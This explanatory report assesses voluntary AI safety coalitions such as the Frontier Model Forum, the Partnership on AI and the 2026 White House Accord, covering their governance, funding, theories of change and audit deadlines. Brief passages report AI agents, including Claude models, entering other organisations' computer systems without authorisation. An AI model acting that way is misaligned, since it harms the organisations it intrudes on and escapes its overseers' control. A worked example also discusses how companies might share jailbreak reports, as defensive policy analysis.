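# Effectiveness of Voluntary Multi-Stakeholder Coalitions in AI Safety

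## What voluntary AI safety coalitions are

A voluntary AI safety coalition is a standing body or joint promise that organisations enter, without any legal obligation, to make artificial intelligence safer. Technology companies announced an early one, the Partnership on AI, in 2016. A recent one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that leaders of six AI and chip companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. A member that falls short of its commitments will usually face no legal penalty, which raises the question of how to tell whether a joint promise between rival companies has any effect.

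In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by six large AI companies, published a brief on biosafety thresholds, the points at which a model's biological capabilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. The brief is an *output*, something the coalition itself produces. If a company then delayed a model because it had crossed a threshold, that would be an *outcome*, a change in what companies do or in how much harm occurs. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the coalition. It matters here because the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* presents the brief as a statement of "emerging industry consensus". Companies that already agreed about the threshold might have acted on it without the Forum.

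Coalitions mostly report outputs, which are easy to count, rather than outcomes. In the Partnership on AI's *ANNUAL REPORT 2025*, chief executive Rebecca Finlay cited contributions to standards discussions at international summits, 13 new partners, two new board members and a new European committee, and concluded that "our collective impact is clear". None of these is a change in how a company builds or releases AI. Access Now, a digital rights group that was a partner for about a year, had hoped for such changes. In its resignation letter of October 2020, it wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". One disappointed member's account is weak evidence, and Access Now also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, which the Partnership's outputs could not accommodate.

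A *pledge* is a public promise that several companies make jointly, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The White House Accord is one example. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), it commits each signatory to an independent external audit of its safety controls but sets no penalties, so a company that never hired an auditor would damage only its reputation. A coalition is *multi-stakeholder* if it includes groups with different interests, such as companies, civil society, researchers and governments. The Partnership on AI is multi-stakeholder because its board has included people from both Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union.

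### Four kinds of coalition

People use the word "coalition" for arrangements that have little in common. The most important differences for judging them are who makes the decisions and what obligations members have.

| Kind | Examples | Who decides | What members owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-only body | Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, with one board appointment each | Fees for at least three years, participation, evidence of safety processes |
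| Mixed body | Partnership on AI | A board with equal numbers from companies and non-profits | A yearly contribution from companies; no duty to adopt recommendations |
| Technical consortium | MLCommons, C2PA, Agentic AI Foundation | Member organisations, largely through technical working groups | Usually dues; compliance with a standard only if they choose to use it |
| Government-convened pledge | White House commitments (2023), Seoul commitments (2024), White House Accord (2026) | Governments and companies settle the text; each company carries it out | Whatever the text promises, without legal penalty |

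Technical consortia are probably the least familiar of these. MLCommons builds shared tests for AI systems, and C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains a standard for recording where a picture or video came from. Such consortia can grow very fast. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which works on common standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), launched in December 2025 and had 305 members by October 2026, in gold, silver and associate tiers. Its recent gold members include the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada as well as software firms. A membership this large and varied shows demand for a common standard, but it is not evidence that agents have become safer.

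The categories also overlap in membership. MLCommons has joined the Partnership on AI. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, appears on the board rosters of both the Partnership and the Frontier Model Forum. Four of the six companies that signed the Accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Forum, while Nvidia and xAI do not. This overlap makes it hard to tell which coalition, if any, caused a company to change its practices. If Microsoft tightens its testing next year, the Partnership and the Forum could each cite the change in an annual report, though Microsoft might have made it for its own reasons.

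### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The news list in the Forum's *Publications* shows no new members since then, although it has entries up to the end of July 2026. All six members are frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) or companies that deploy such models at scale.

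The Frontier Model Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Its main concern is large-scale danger to the public, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. By the summer of 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The Forum's *Our mission* identifies it as a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations, and rules out lobbying. The Forum does send comments to US government agencies, and it lists testimony at a congressional hearing in June 2026.

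A company has to meet three criteria to join, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out:

- **Capability.** The company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A firm some months behind the leader can therefore still get in.
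- **Track record of safety.** The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and support outside research and evaluation. It must also have review processes that could delay or suspend a release.
- **Intention to contribute.** The company must take part in the Forum's activities and support its safety work financially for at least three years.

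The safety criterion is stricter than anything the Partnership on AI asks of its partners, but it concerns processes. An applicant must show that its reviews are allowed to delay a release, but doesn't have to show that they ever have. The criterion also means that members differ from other companies before they join, which will complicate any later comparison between members and non-members.

The member companies fully control the Forum. All six board members listed in the annual report work for member firms, mostly in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. A copy of the Forum's tax filing for the year to June 2024, hosted on the website Siviq, confirms that each voting member may appoint one director. The filing counts four of the five voting directors at that time as independent, but the test is roughly whether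 the Forum itself pays the director, so a salaried OpenAI employee can qualify.

So the Forum is not multi-stakeholder in who makes its decisions, though it does consult more widely. Outside biosafety experts attend its working group, and philanthropists helped finance the $12 million AI Safety Fund, a research fund that the Forum now manages, but none of them has a vote on the board. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the founding companies originally promised an Advisory Board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide strategy. The Forum's current account of its governance mentions only an executive director and the operating board of company representatives.

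The Forum is also small. Member fees fund its operations, and its annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. My guess from these totals is that each member paid a flat fee of $500,000, with four firms paying in the first year and six in the second. Programmes took between 55% and 61% of spending in the two years, and administration took most of the rest. The Forum started slowly. According to its tax filing, it took in $2,000,000 of dues in the year to June 2024 and spent $1,026,420, including $202,278 on legal fees and $165,105 on advertising. Its executive director started in October 2023 and its first other employee the following March.

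AI companies, by comparison, have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure. Much of the expertise the Forum draws on comes from within its member companies and does not appear in its accounts, so the difference in spending does not show that the Forum can have little effect. Its budget does, however, limit what its own staff could check or test independently.

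### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is older and broader, and spends more. Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016. Writing for DeepMind in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) said it aimed to provide a forum for open discussion, improve public understanding of AI and develop best practices on difficult ethical questions. Apple soon became a funder too. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a co-chair, promised a "fiercely independent" organisation in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*.

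Several rules are meant to ensure that independence. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and non-profits. The board approves overall strategy but does not decide the substance or results of individual projects, so that a director cannot suppress a recommendation that would cost their employer money. Companies' main funding goes to general operations, and they cannot earmark it for a favoured programme.

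The equal split holds in practice. The Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists 18 directors in a board roster from before March 2026, when the BBC's Jatin Aythora replaced Apple's Jerremy Holland as chair. Nine directors come from companies, including Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine come from universities, foundations, advocacy groups and similar bodies, if one counts the BBC as not-for-profit.

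Equal seats do not guarantee equal influence. In 2020, while the parity rule was in force, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" within the Partnership.

Any company or organisation can apply to join the Partnership on AI, but the board must approve new partners. It had 142 partners in mid-2026, according to its *Our Partners* page. They include associations of newspapers and broadcasters, human rights groups, banks, universities and at least one government body, the Korea AI Safety Institute. The Partnership's work is similarly broad, covering synthetic media, the effect of AI on workers, fairness and inclusion, and the safety of the most capable models. Partners can attend meetings, help to write guidance, sit on steering committees and apply the Partnership's recommendations in their own organisations. The Partnership lists no consequence for partners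 that ignore the recommendations.

The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners, but not Anthropic, Nvidia or xAI, which are also important developers.

That report puts the Partnership's revenue at 53% corporate and 47% philanthropic. Total revenue in 2024 was $9.0 million against expenses of $8.4 million, according to the tax records in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. That revenue is about three times the Forum's latest figure. The 2024 surplus followed five consecutive years of deficits, during which the Partnership's net assets fell from $13.9 million at the end of 2018 to $6.6 million at the end of 2023. The ban on earmarking stops a company from buying a particular result, but a company can still leave and stop contributing, and the loss would presumably matter to an organisation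 with that record of deficits.

### Why rivals join

Companies rarely explain in detail why they enter a coalition, so motives have to be pieced together from public statements and timing. Four recur.

Reputation is one motive companies will admit to for joining a coalition. A scandal at one AI company can make customers wary of all of them, so competitors have a reason to care about each other's conduct. When the Partnership on AI launched, Amazon's Ralf Herbrich told the press that it would "improve customer trust and benefit society" (Fortune, 2016).

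The prospect of regulation is another motive. In July 2023 President Biden met seven AI companies to seek voluntary safeguards and discuss future rules. AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum* notes that four of the seven formed the Forum about a week later. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that they wanted to show the industry could organise itself. Avoiding law is not the only motive, though. Before the 2026 Accord the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both pushed for government guardrails, while Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation". When federal oversight did not come, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly began planning their own standards authority. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) compares it to FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

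Companies can also detect some threats better by working together. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more advanced one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* gives two reasons for their concern. The copies may lack safeguards, such as limits on help with making a deadly pathogen. They also undercut the American companies on price, which US officials estimate loses them billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies would have had good reason to share this information even if the copies were safe, so it is hard to say how much of the collaboration is safety work and how much is meant to protect their business.

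Public pressure often determines when developers make voluntary commitments. The Accord came after AI agents from several companies had hacked into other firms, and while campaigners and Democrats in Congress were calling for stronger protections. Some of that pressure comes from alliances such as the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations that aims to redirect AI development. These alliances are coalitions in the everyday sense, but they press developers from the outside, unlike bodies and pledges in which developers themselves take on commitments.

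Civil society groups join for different reasons than companies do. Access Now joined the Partnership hoping to "make an impact on corporate behavior" and left when it saw no such impact. A company that joined to win customers' trust could have been satisfied with the same year's work.

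## How coalition work is supposed to make AI safer

Members with such different motives may expect different things from the same coalition. A *theory of change* states these expectations as a series of steps from a coalition's activities to the result it wants, with the assumptions behind each step. People can then check each step and find the one that failed.

The method comes from the evaluation of American anti-poverty programmes. The sociologist Carol Weiss proposed it in 1995, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, for projects that tried to improve schools, health care, housing and jobs in a poor neighbourhood all at once. Evaluators had relied on neighbourhood statistics such as crime and unemployment rates, which can change for reasons unrelated to the project. Nobody knew how many years the project's effects would take to appear.

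Weiss used the example of a job-training course for disadvantaged young people. They have to hear about the course, sign up, attend regularly and learn what the trainers teach. Then they have to look for work, find vacancies nearby, persuade an employer to take them on, and stay. Weiss lists 15 such steps and argues that even the best courses raised employment by only about 5 to 10 percent because many of the steps often go wrong. An evaluator who measured employment alone would see only a small effect, but following the steps could show whether the problem was the teaching or a shortage of local jobs.

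People usually build a theory of change by starting with the goal and working backwards. Suppose an AI coalition wants to stop chatbots from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The *preconditions* are what must be true first: developers know how to test for such help, run the tests before release, and hold back or safeguard any model that fails. The *activities* are what the coalition does to bring these about, such as publishing a common test. The *assumptions* explain why the activities should work, for example that companies will run a test that might delay their own product. Each link in the theory also needs an observation, chosen in advance, that would count against it, such as a member releasing a model without running the common test.

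An evaluator of an anti-smoking programme can stop at counting the people who quit, because medical research has already shown that quitting improves health. In AI safety, few links between a practice and its benefit are as well established, so a coalition that counts how many companies adopted a practice can't assume that the practice made AI safer. Weiss also warned that people may state their theories too loosely for any data to contradict them. Theories of change later became common, but Rogers, in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, found that evaluators often used them simplistically.

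### Five routes to safety

A coalition might make AI safer by at least five routes, and one coalition can use several. Weiss advised evaluators to follow several theories at once, and to drop one only when the evidence showed that its effects had gradually stopped.

**Common practices.** Experts from several organisations write guidance, and companies adopt it, which is meant to prevent harm that their old practices would have allowed. Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* reports that Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on sourcing data enrichment work (the human labour of labelling and preparing data) in 2022. It also reports that 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and TikTok, described in 2024 how they had applied the Partnership's framework for synthetic media. The assumption most likely to fail is that companies will adopt a practice even when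 it is burdensome. Guidance that every member can accept may be close to what they already do, so a company could adopt it in full and change very little.

Coalition members can warn each other about attacks. Developers build their models in similar ways, so a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's. A warning gives the others a chance to fix the problem before attackers reach them. This works only if companies are willing to admit their weaknesses to competitors, which is probably the shakiest assumption.

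**Pooled research money** from companies and donors supports research that no single company would finance because its rivals would benefit equally. Weiss found a similar hope in the neighbourhood projects, whose designers expected about half a million dollars a year to make a significant difference to a whole community. One explanation was that this money would redirect the much larger sums that local agencies already spent. The AI Safety Fund also needs to influence how larger sums than its own are spent. The weakest assumption is that developers will use the results, because even grantees with excellent projects have no power over how a company trains its next model.

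Companies in a coalition make a public promise together, and each is supposed to keep it because breaking it would be embarrassing. For this to work, the promise must be specific enough that a company could clearly break it, outsiders must be able to see the breach, and somebody whose opinion matters to the company must care. The second condition is the most likely to fail, because much of what AI companies promise, such as testing a model before release, happens where customers and journalists can't see it.

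A coalition's voluntary rules can become law. Once companies show that the rules are workable, lawmakers can adopt them and bind companies that never joined the coalition. The Partnership on AI notes that the White House's AI Bill of Rights cited its work on documenting AI systems in 2022, and that the Partnership helped draft the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act in 2025. The AI Bill of Rights was non-binding, however, so the citation created no legal duty. This route to safer AI also assumes that lawmakers will make the demanding parts of a draft compulsory, which is the assumption most likely to fail. They might instead treat a mild industry draft as the most they can reasonably ask for and pass a weaker law than they would have written themselves, in which case the coalition would have made AI less safe.

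### A worked example: sharing a jailbreak

Coalitions are supposed to make AI safer partly by sharing warnings between companies. Suppose a tester at Company A discovers a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Company A tells the coalition, which warns a rival, Company B.

| Link | Evidence it would need | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A reports the jailbreak | A's internal log of weaknesses found, compared with its reports to the coalition, both with dates | A reports only minor weaknesses, or waits for months |
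| B receives the report | Confirmation that B's safeguards team read it and could reproduce the attack | The report stays with B's lawyers, or leaves out a crucial detail |
| B tests its own models | Test results for each model, including those that resisted the attack | B assumes that its models are different and doesn't check |
| B fixes the weakness | Success rates before and after the fix, using new variants of the attack | B blocks the exact wording and nothing else |
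| Fewer attacks succeed | The rate of successful attacks in real use, compared with a similar developer that got no warning | Attackers switch to another jailbreak or another company's model |

The coalition itself could collect very little of this evidence. It can count the reports it receives but not the weaknesses that companies keep to themselves, so it can't tell whether a hundred reports are nearly everything that members found or only a tenth of it. Answering that would require the companies' internal logs, which companies have good reasons to keep private. An assessor independent of the companies could compare the logs with the reports without publishing either.

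A drop in successful attacks is the hardest effect to establish, because companies see only the attacks they catch and may miss some that succeed. If Company B improves its monitoring and its safeguards at the same time, it could count more successful attacks even as its models become safer. The time between Company A's discovery of a weakness and Company B's fix might be a more practical measure. An evaluator could compare it with the time a similar developer outside the coalition took to fix the same weakness.

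Without the coalition, Company B might have found the jailbreak itself a week later. Its logs would show whether it already knew about it.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the effect can shrink along the chain. Suppose A finds 100 weaknesses and reports 50. B's engineers receive 45 of the reports, find that 27 of the attacks work on their own model, and fix 22. If B would have found half of those 22 just as quickly on its own, sharing made a difference in 11 of the original 100 cases. Perfect delivery of the reports would raise this only to 12. Persuading A to report everything would double it to about 22, assuming the weaknesses A now hides are similar to the ones it reports. A coalition with these numbers should therefore work on companies' willingness to report before it spends money on a better delivery system.

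The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information of this kind. In its slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, the Forum distinguishes such sharing from containing and repairing an incident, which it assigns to a company's internal teams and the affected parties. An agreement to share therefore covers only the first two links in the table and leaves testing and fixing to each company.

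### What coalitions have written down

The Frontier Model Forum describes its purpose through three mandates, which match the routes of common practices, research and warnings. The mandates name activities and a general aim but don't explain how the activities lead to that aim. The Forum's *Progress Update* does describe one connection, stating that shared information has become important to the Forum's work on best practices and safety science.

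The Partnership on AI has gone further. It adopted an explicit theory of change in 2021, after consulting nearly 100 partners. Partnership on AI's *How We Work* sets out three results that the organisation wants to achieve: meetings that bring diverse groups together, high-quality resources, and public reports on progress. These should contribute to four outcomes:

- an international, inclusive and equitable community of partners
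- a better-informed public
- new public policies
- changes in practice by partners and others

Only the last of these directly concerns how organisations build and use AI. The Partnership chose to measure its success by the three results, but two of them, meetings and resources, are outputs rather than outcomes. Its progress reports could have covered outcomes, since the Partnership wanted them to demonstrate changes in partners' practice. But it planned them as case studies of progress, which can't show how often partners ignored its advice.

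The Partnership on AI's new theory of change, part of its tenth-anniversary plans in 2026, runs from "Discovery" and "Guidance" through "Scale" to "Impact". Alongside it, organisations will record their actions, progress and outcomes in a public Progress Hub, and an annual report will assess whether those actions are producing real-world results. According to a Partnership press release, the public will be able to use the Hub from spring 2027. The annual report is an improvement on counting meetings because it covers the later stages of the theory of change. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether it draws on more than what organisations choose to submit, since few will volunteer their failures.

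The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit based in Amsterdam, is another coalition with a written theory of change, and it puts pressure on AI companies from outside. It ranks large companies on their social and environmental conduct and runs "Collective Impact Coalitions" of investors, campaigners and researchers, who use the rankings to press companies for specific changes. In its theory of change, these coalitions belong to a "pressure pathway".

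The World Benchmarking Alliance launched a coalition on ethical AI in September 2022. Its main request was that technology companies publish AI principles. The Alliance's *How bringing stakeholders together can influence companies and facilitate action* gives the results after a year. Investors had approached 44 companies, of which 28 responded, while 11 stayed silent or refused to talk. Several companies argued that the risks of AI were not material or did not apply to them. Of the 200 companies in the ranking, 19 had published their first AI principles since the launch, bringing the total to 52, and coalition members had engaged with all 19.

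This is better evidence than most coalitions offer. By these figures, no company the coalition left alone published its first principles that year. But the investors may have concentrated on companies already close to publishing. The Alliance's coalition on nature does this deliberately and calls such companies "next movers". The figures also cover only publication, and a company can publish principles without changing how it builds AI.

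World Benchmarking Alliance's *Mobilising multi-stakeholder networks for corporate accountability through our Collective Impact Coalitions (CICs)* (2025) examines how the Alliance's coalitions were working. The Alliance's own evaluation team wrote the study after observing meetings and interviewing staff and some participants. The team found that a 2023 coalition on regenerative agriculture struggled because companies, academics and campaigners could not agree on what the term meant. It was unclear what the coalition was asking for, and investors stayed away. Too little money and staff time made things worse.

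Growth also led some members of the larger coalitions to free-ride, leaving a few others to do the work, and several interviewees preferred a small, committed group to a large, passive one. The ethical AI coalition had 74 members by then, only six of them civil society organisations, and the Alliance had earlier found it hard to get investors and campaigners to act together. The study covers how coalitions hold together in much more detail than what companies do afterwards. According to the study, most of the coalitions were too young to have contributed much to wider norms, which are central to the Alliance's theory.

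### Do members need to share a theory?

Members who try to write down a theory of change may discover that they disagree. Weiss expected this to be painful, and thought that publishing the theory could expose a project to political attack. She still thought the exercise worthwhile, because people with different theories can undo each other's work. She gave the example of a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection but works for a supervisor who wants children to earn approval by learning their numbers and colours.

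The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was less worried by this kind of disagreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. If they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

Stix and Maas (2021) applied this idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They were concerned about a split between researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more powerful future systems. Both groups might support more caution in publishing research that criminals could misuse, the first to protect today's victims and the second to build habits that will matter when AI is more dangerous. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when the dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is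 urgent.

The strongest argument for Stix and Maas's approach is that it lets people act together now. They point to the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists maintained a high level of agreement on concrete policy goals, which helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. An AI company and a digital rights group may never agree on whether the company should build a more powerful model, but they could agree on how to test it.

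Stix and Maas also warn that members who haven't discussed their reasons don't know where their agreement ends, so it may collapse when a new question comes up. A quick agreement on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. The worst case is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the members' differences and commits them to nothing. Sunstein wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) that agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech is crucial to making constitutions. But a country with a constitution usually has courts with the authority to decide what the abstractions require, and a voluntary coalition has no equivalent.

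In *Collective Impact*, Kania and Kramer (2011), consultants at the firm FSG, ask for much more agreement. Their main example was Strive, an education project in Cincinnati that brought together some 300 local leaders. They argue that a successful coalition needs a common agenda, shared measurement, activities that reinforce one another, continuous communication, and a "backbone" organisation with its own staff. They call a common agenda "illusory" unless members also agree on how to measure success, and complain that multi-stakeholder initiatives typically lack both shared measurement and the staff to hold anyone accountable.

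Because Strive's preschools all measured results the same way, they could see that children were falling behind in the summer before kindergarten. They introduced a summer session together, and average readiness scores across the region rose by 10 percent in a year. An AI coalition whose members all measured jailbreaks the same way might also notice a shared weakness quickly.

This model takes a lot of money and, especially, time. Strive's backbone organization cost $1.5 million a year, and its working groups met for two hours every two weeks for three years. Kania and Kramer found that chief executives in successful projects met at least monthly and could not send deputies. The heads of rival AI companies seem unlikely to do that. *Advancing positive social determinants of health through collective impact* also records critics' objections that the model is too top-down and shifts responsibility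 away from government.

The evidence for the collective impact model is encouraging but limited. In *When Collective Impact Has an Impact*, Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues (2018) studied 25 projects and examined eight closely, testing rival explanations for their results. They concluded that the approach had contributed to changes such as a cleaner river and fewer teenage births. However, they chose those eight partly because they had already succeeded, and did not compare the approach with other kinds of collaboration. The group that commissioned the study was partly an initiative of FSG, Kania and Kramer's firm.

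*Does Collective Impact Really Make an Impact*, a summary by two of the researchers in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that the successful projects most often emphasised the common agenda and the backbone organisation. Shared measurement was among the rarest of the five conditions, although participants who had it considered it an important cause of change. The eight projects took 4 to 24 years to show results, far longer than AI companies usually plan for.

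The two views overlap. Kania and Kramer accept that members will keep disagreeing about many things, as long as they share the main goals. Stix and Maas want agreements to stay close to concrete actions. The regenerative agriculture coalition would have failed either standard, because its members had not agreed on what they wanted companies to do.

How much coalition members need to agree on the purpose of their work probably depends on the type of work. Warnings can work with very little agreement. Company A may report a jailbreak to protect the industry's reputation, and Company B may fix it for fear of a terrorist attack, but their motives don't change the fix. Drafting rules for lawmakers requires more agreement, because a company that joined to keep regulation away and a campaign group that joined to help write it want opposite things from the same document. If they never discuss this,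 the company can get its way by keeping the draft voluntary.

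## How members agree on goals and measures of success

Whoever writes the first draft of a joint promise has a lot of influence over the final version, because other members find it easier to object to a sentence than to replace the document. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, reportedly wrote the first draft of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the pledge to a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before the signing, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Politico confirmed the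 account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. So the people credited with the wording either ran companies that would have to carry it out or worked for an administration that favoured light regulation.

Six executives signed the Accord alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. Hindustan Times lists others who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software firm Palantir. The missing signatures of Microsoft and Amazon matter most because both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so one might expect them to join a promise about frontier models.

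A company in a voluntary coalition can most simply avoid a measure by refusing to sign, but this exempts only that company. A company with political influence may be able to stop the measure for everyone. In May 2026 the White House shelved an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had persuaded officials to drop the order, although OpenAI supported it. Musk and Meta denied swaying the decision, Gulf News reported in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* If Semafor's account is right, two of the Accord's six signatories had already shown they could block a stronger measure, and the other four would have known this when they received the draft.

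### What the six companies signed

The Accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and *alignment* (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
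2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the four layers into law over time might make sense. The passage about hacking responds to recent incidents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

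Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", though each company interprets this one for itself.

The harshest reading of the Accord's wording comes from a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, a CFIUS agreement with a company must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The Accord introduces its four layers with "we believe each company should implement". The negotiator says a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nothing a company does could prove the statement false. The Accord uses the firmer "will" only where the companies promise to meet.

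The Accord ends with the signatories' statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A signatory would therefore break its word if it never hired an auditor, but it could keep its word by hiring a friendly auditor and showing it very little.

### Why vague wording is often the price of agreement

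Many coalitions and standards bodies decide by consensus, which does not have to be unanimous. The International Organization for Standardization defines consensus as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. In a coalition of six companies, each company probably counts as an important part, so sustained opposition from one could prevent consensus.

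Suppose six companies are negotiating a rule on audits. They rate possible rules from 0 (no audit) to 10 (permanent outside inspectors who can publish what they like), and the strictest rules they would accept are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. If all six have to agree, the rule can't be stricter than 2. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program". If four votes were enough, the rule could rise to 5. But nobody can force the two outvoted companies to stay in a voluntary coalition, so the choice may be between a weak rule for six companies and a stricter one for four. The stricter rule isn't obviously safer, since the two companies that leave may be the ones that most need an audit.

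Members can avoid this choice by using vague wording. If the rule calls for a "robust" audit, the company at 2 can read that as 2 and the company at 9 can read it as 9, so all six can sign without changing their plans.

The Accord fits this pattern fairly well. In mid-September 2026, Amodei called for regulation of every American frontier developer, with outside audits and permanent evaluators working inside each company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and committed to embedded evaluators, while Musk posted that "Dario is right", as Nautilus reported in *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Two weeks later all three companies signed the Accord, which includes no embedded evaluators and does not mention slowing down. One explanation is that the Accord was limited to what the less willing signatories would accept. Another is that Amodei wanted a law because it would bind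 his competitors too, and he may have been less keen on strict rules that others could ignore.

Several of the Accord's terms are open to interpretation. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, pointed out that it defines neither "alignment" nor "robust internal controls" and proposes no way to measure them. The word "independent" can also be read loosely. For example, the Frontier Model Forum could count a salaried employee of a member company as an independent director in its tax filing. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" might allow a company to pay for a few tests of one model instead of an examination of how the company works.

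Coalitions have good reason not to fix their tests in advance. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* argues that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are already changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The pace of change is a much weaker reason to leave open who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and who reads the results, because none of those depends on the latest model.

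Zuckerberg defended the Accord as "a start", and vague agreements can indeed become more precise. This one did so within ten weeks.

### The December deadlines

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six signatories and agreed on deadlines. The table is based on the White House statement, as quoted by CNA (2026) and in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Its last column gives a low-effort way a company could meet each deadline.

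| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | A cheap way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Rename an existing team and give the auditor a narrow contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor alignment | Announce controls that start in two years |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls | Write down what the company already does |
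| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | Hold one short meeting |

These deadlines improve on a text that had no timetable. From 1 January anyone can ask a signatory to name its auditor, and a company that has none will have missed a specific date. But the deadlines all measure process, so a company could meet every one and still release a model that breaks into a hospital's computers.

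Technical controls are the layer closest to actual safety because they would stop a model from entering somebody else's system, but they have the weakest milestone. By the end of December, companies only have to announce a plan for them. Each company should hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards, so the auditor may begin work without agreed standards to audit against. The statement doesn't make clear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own.

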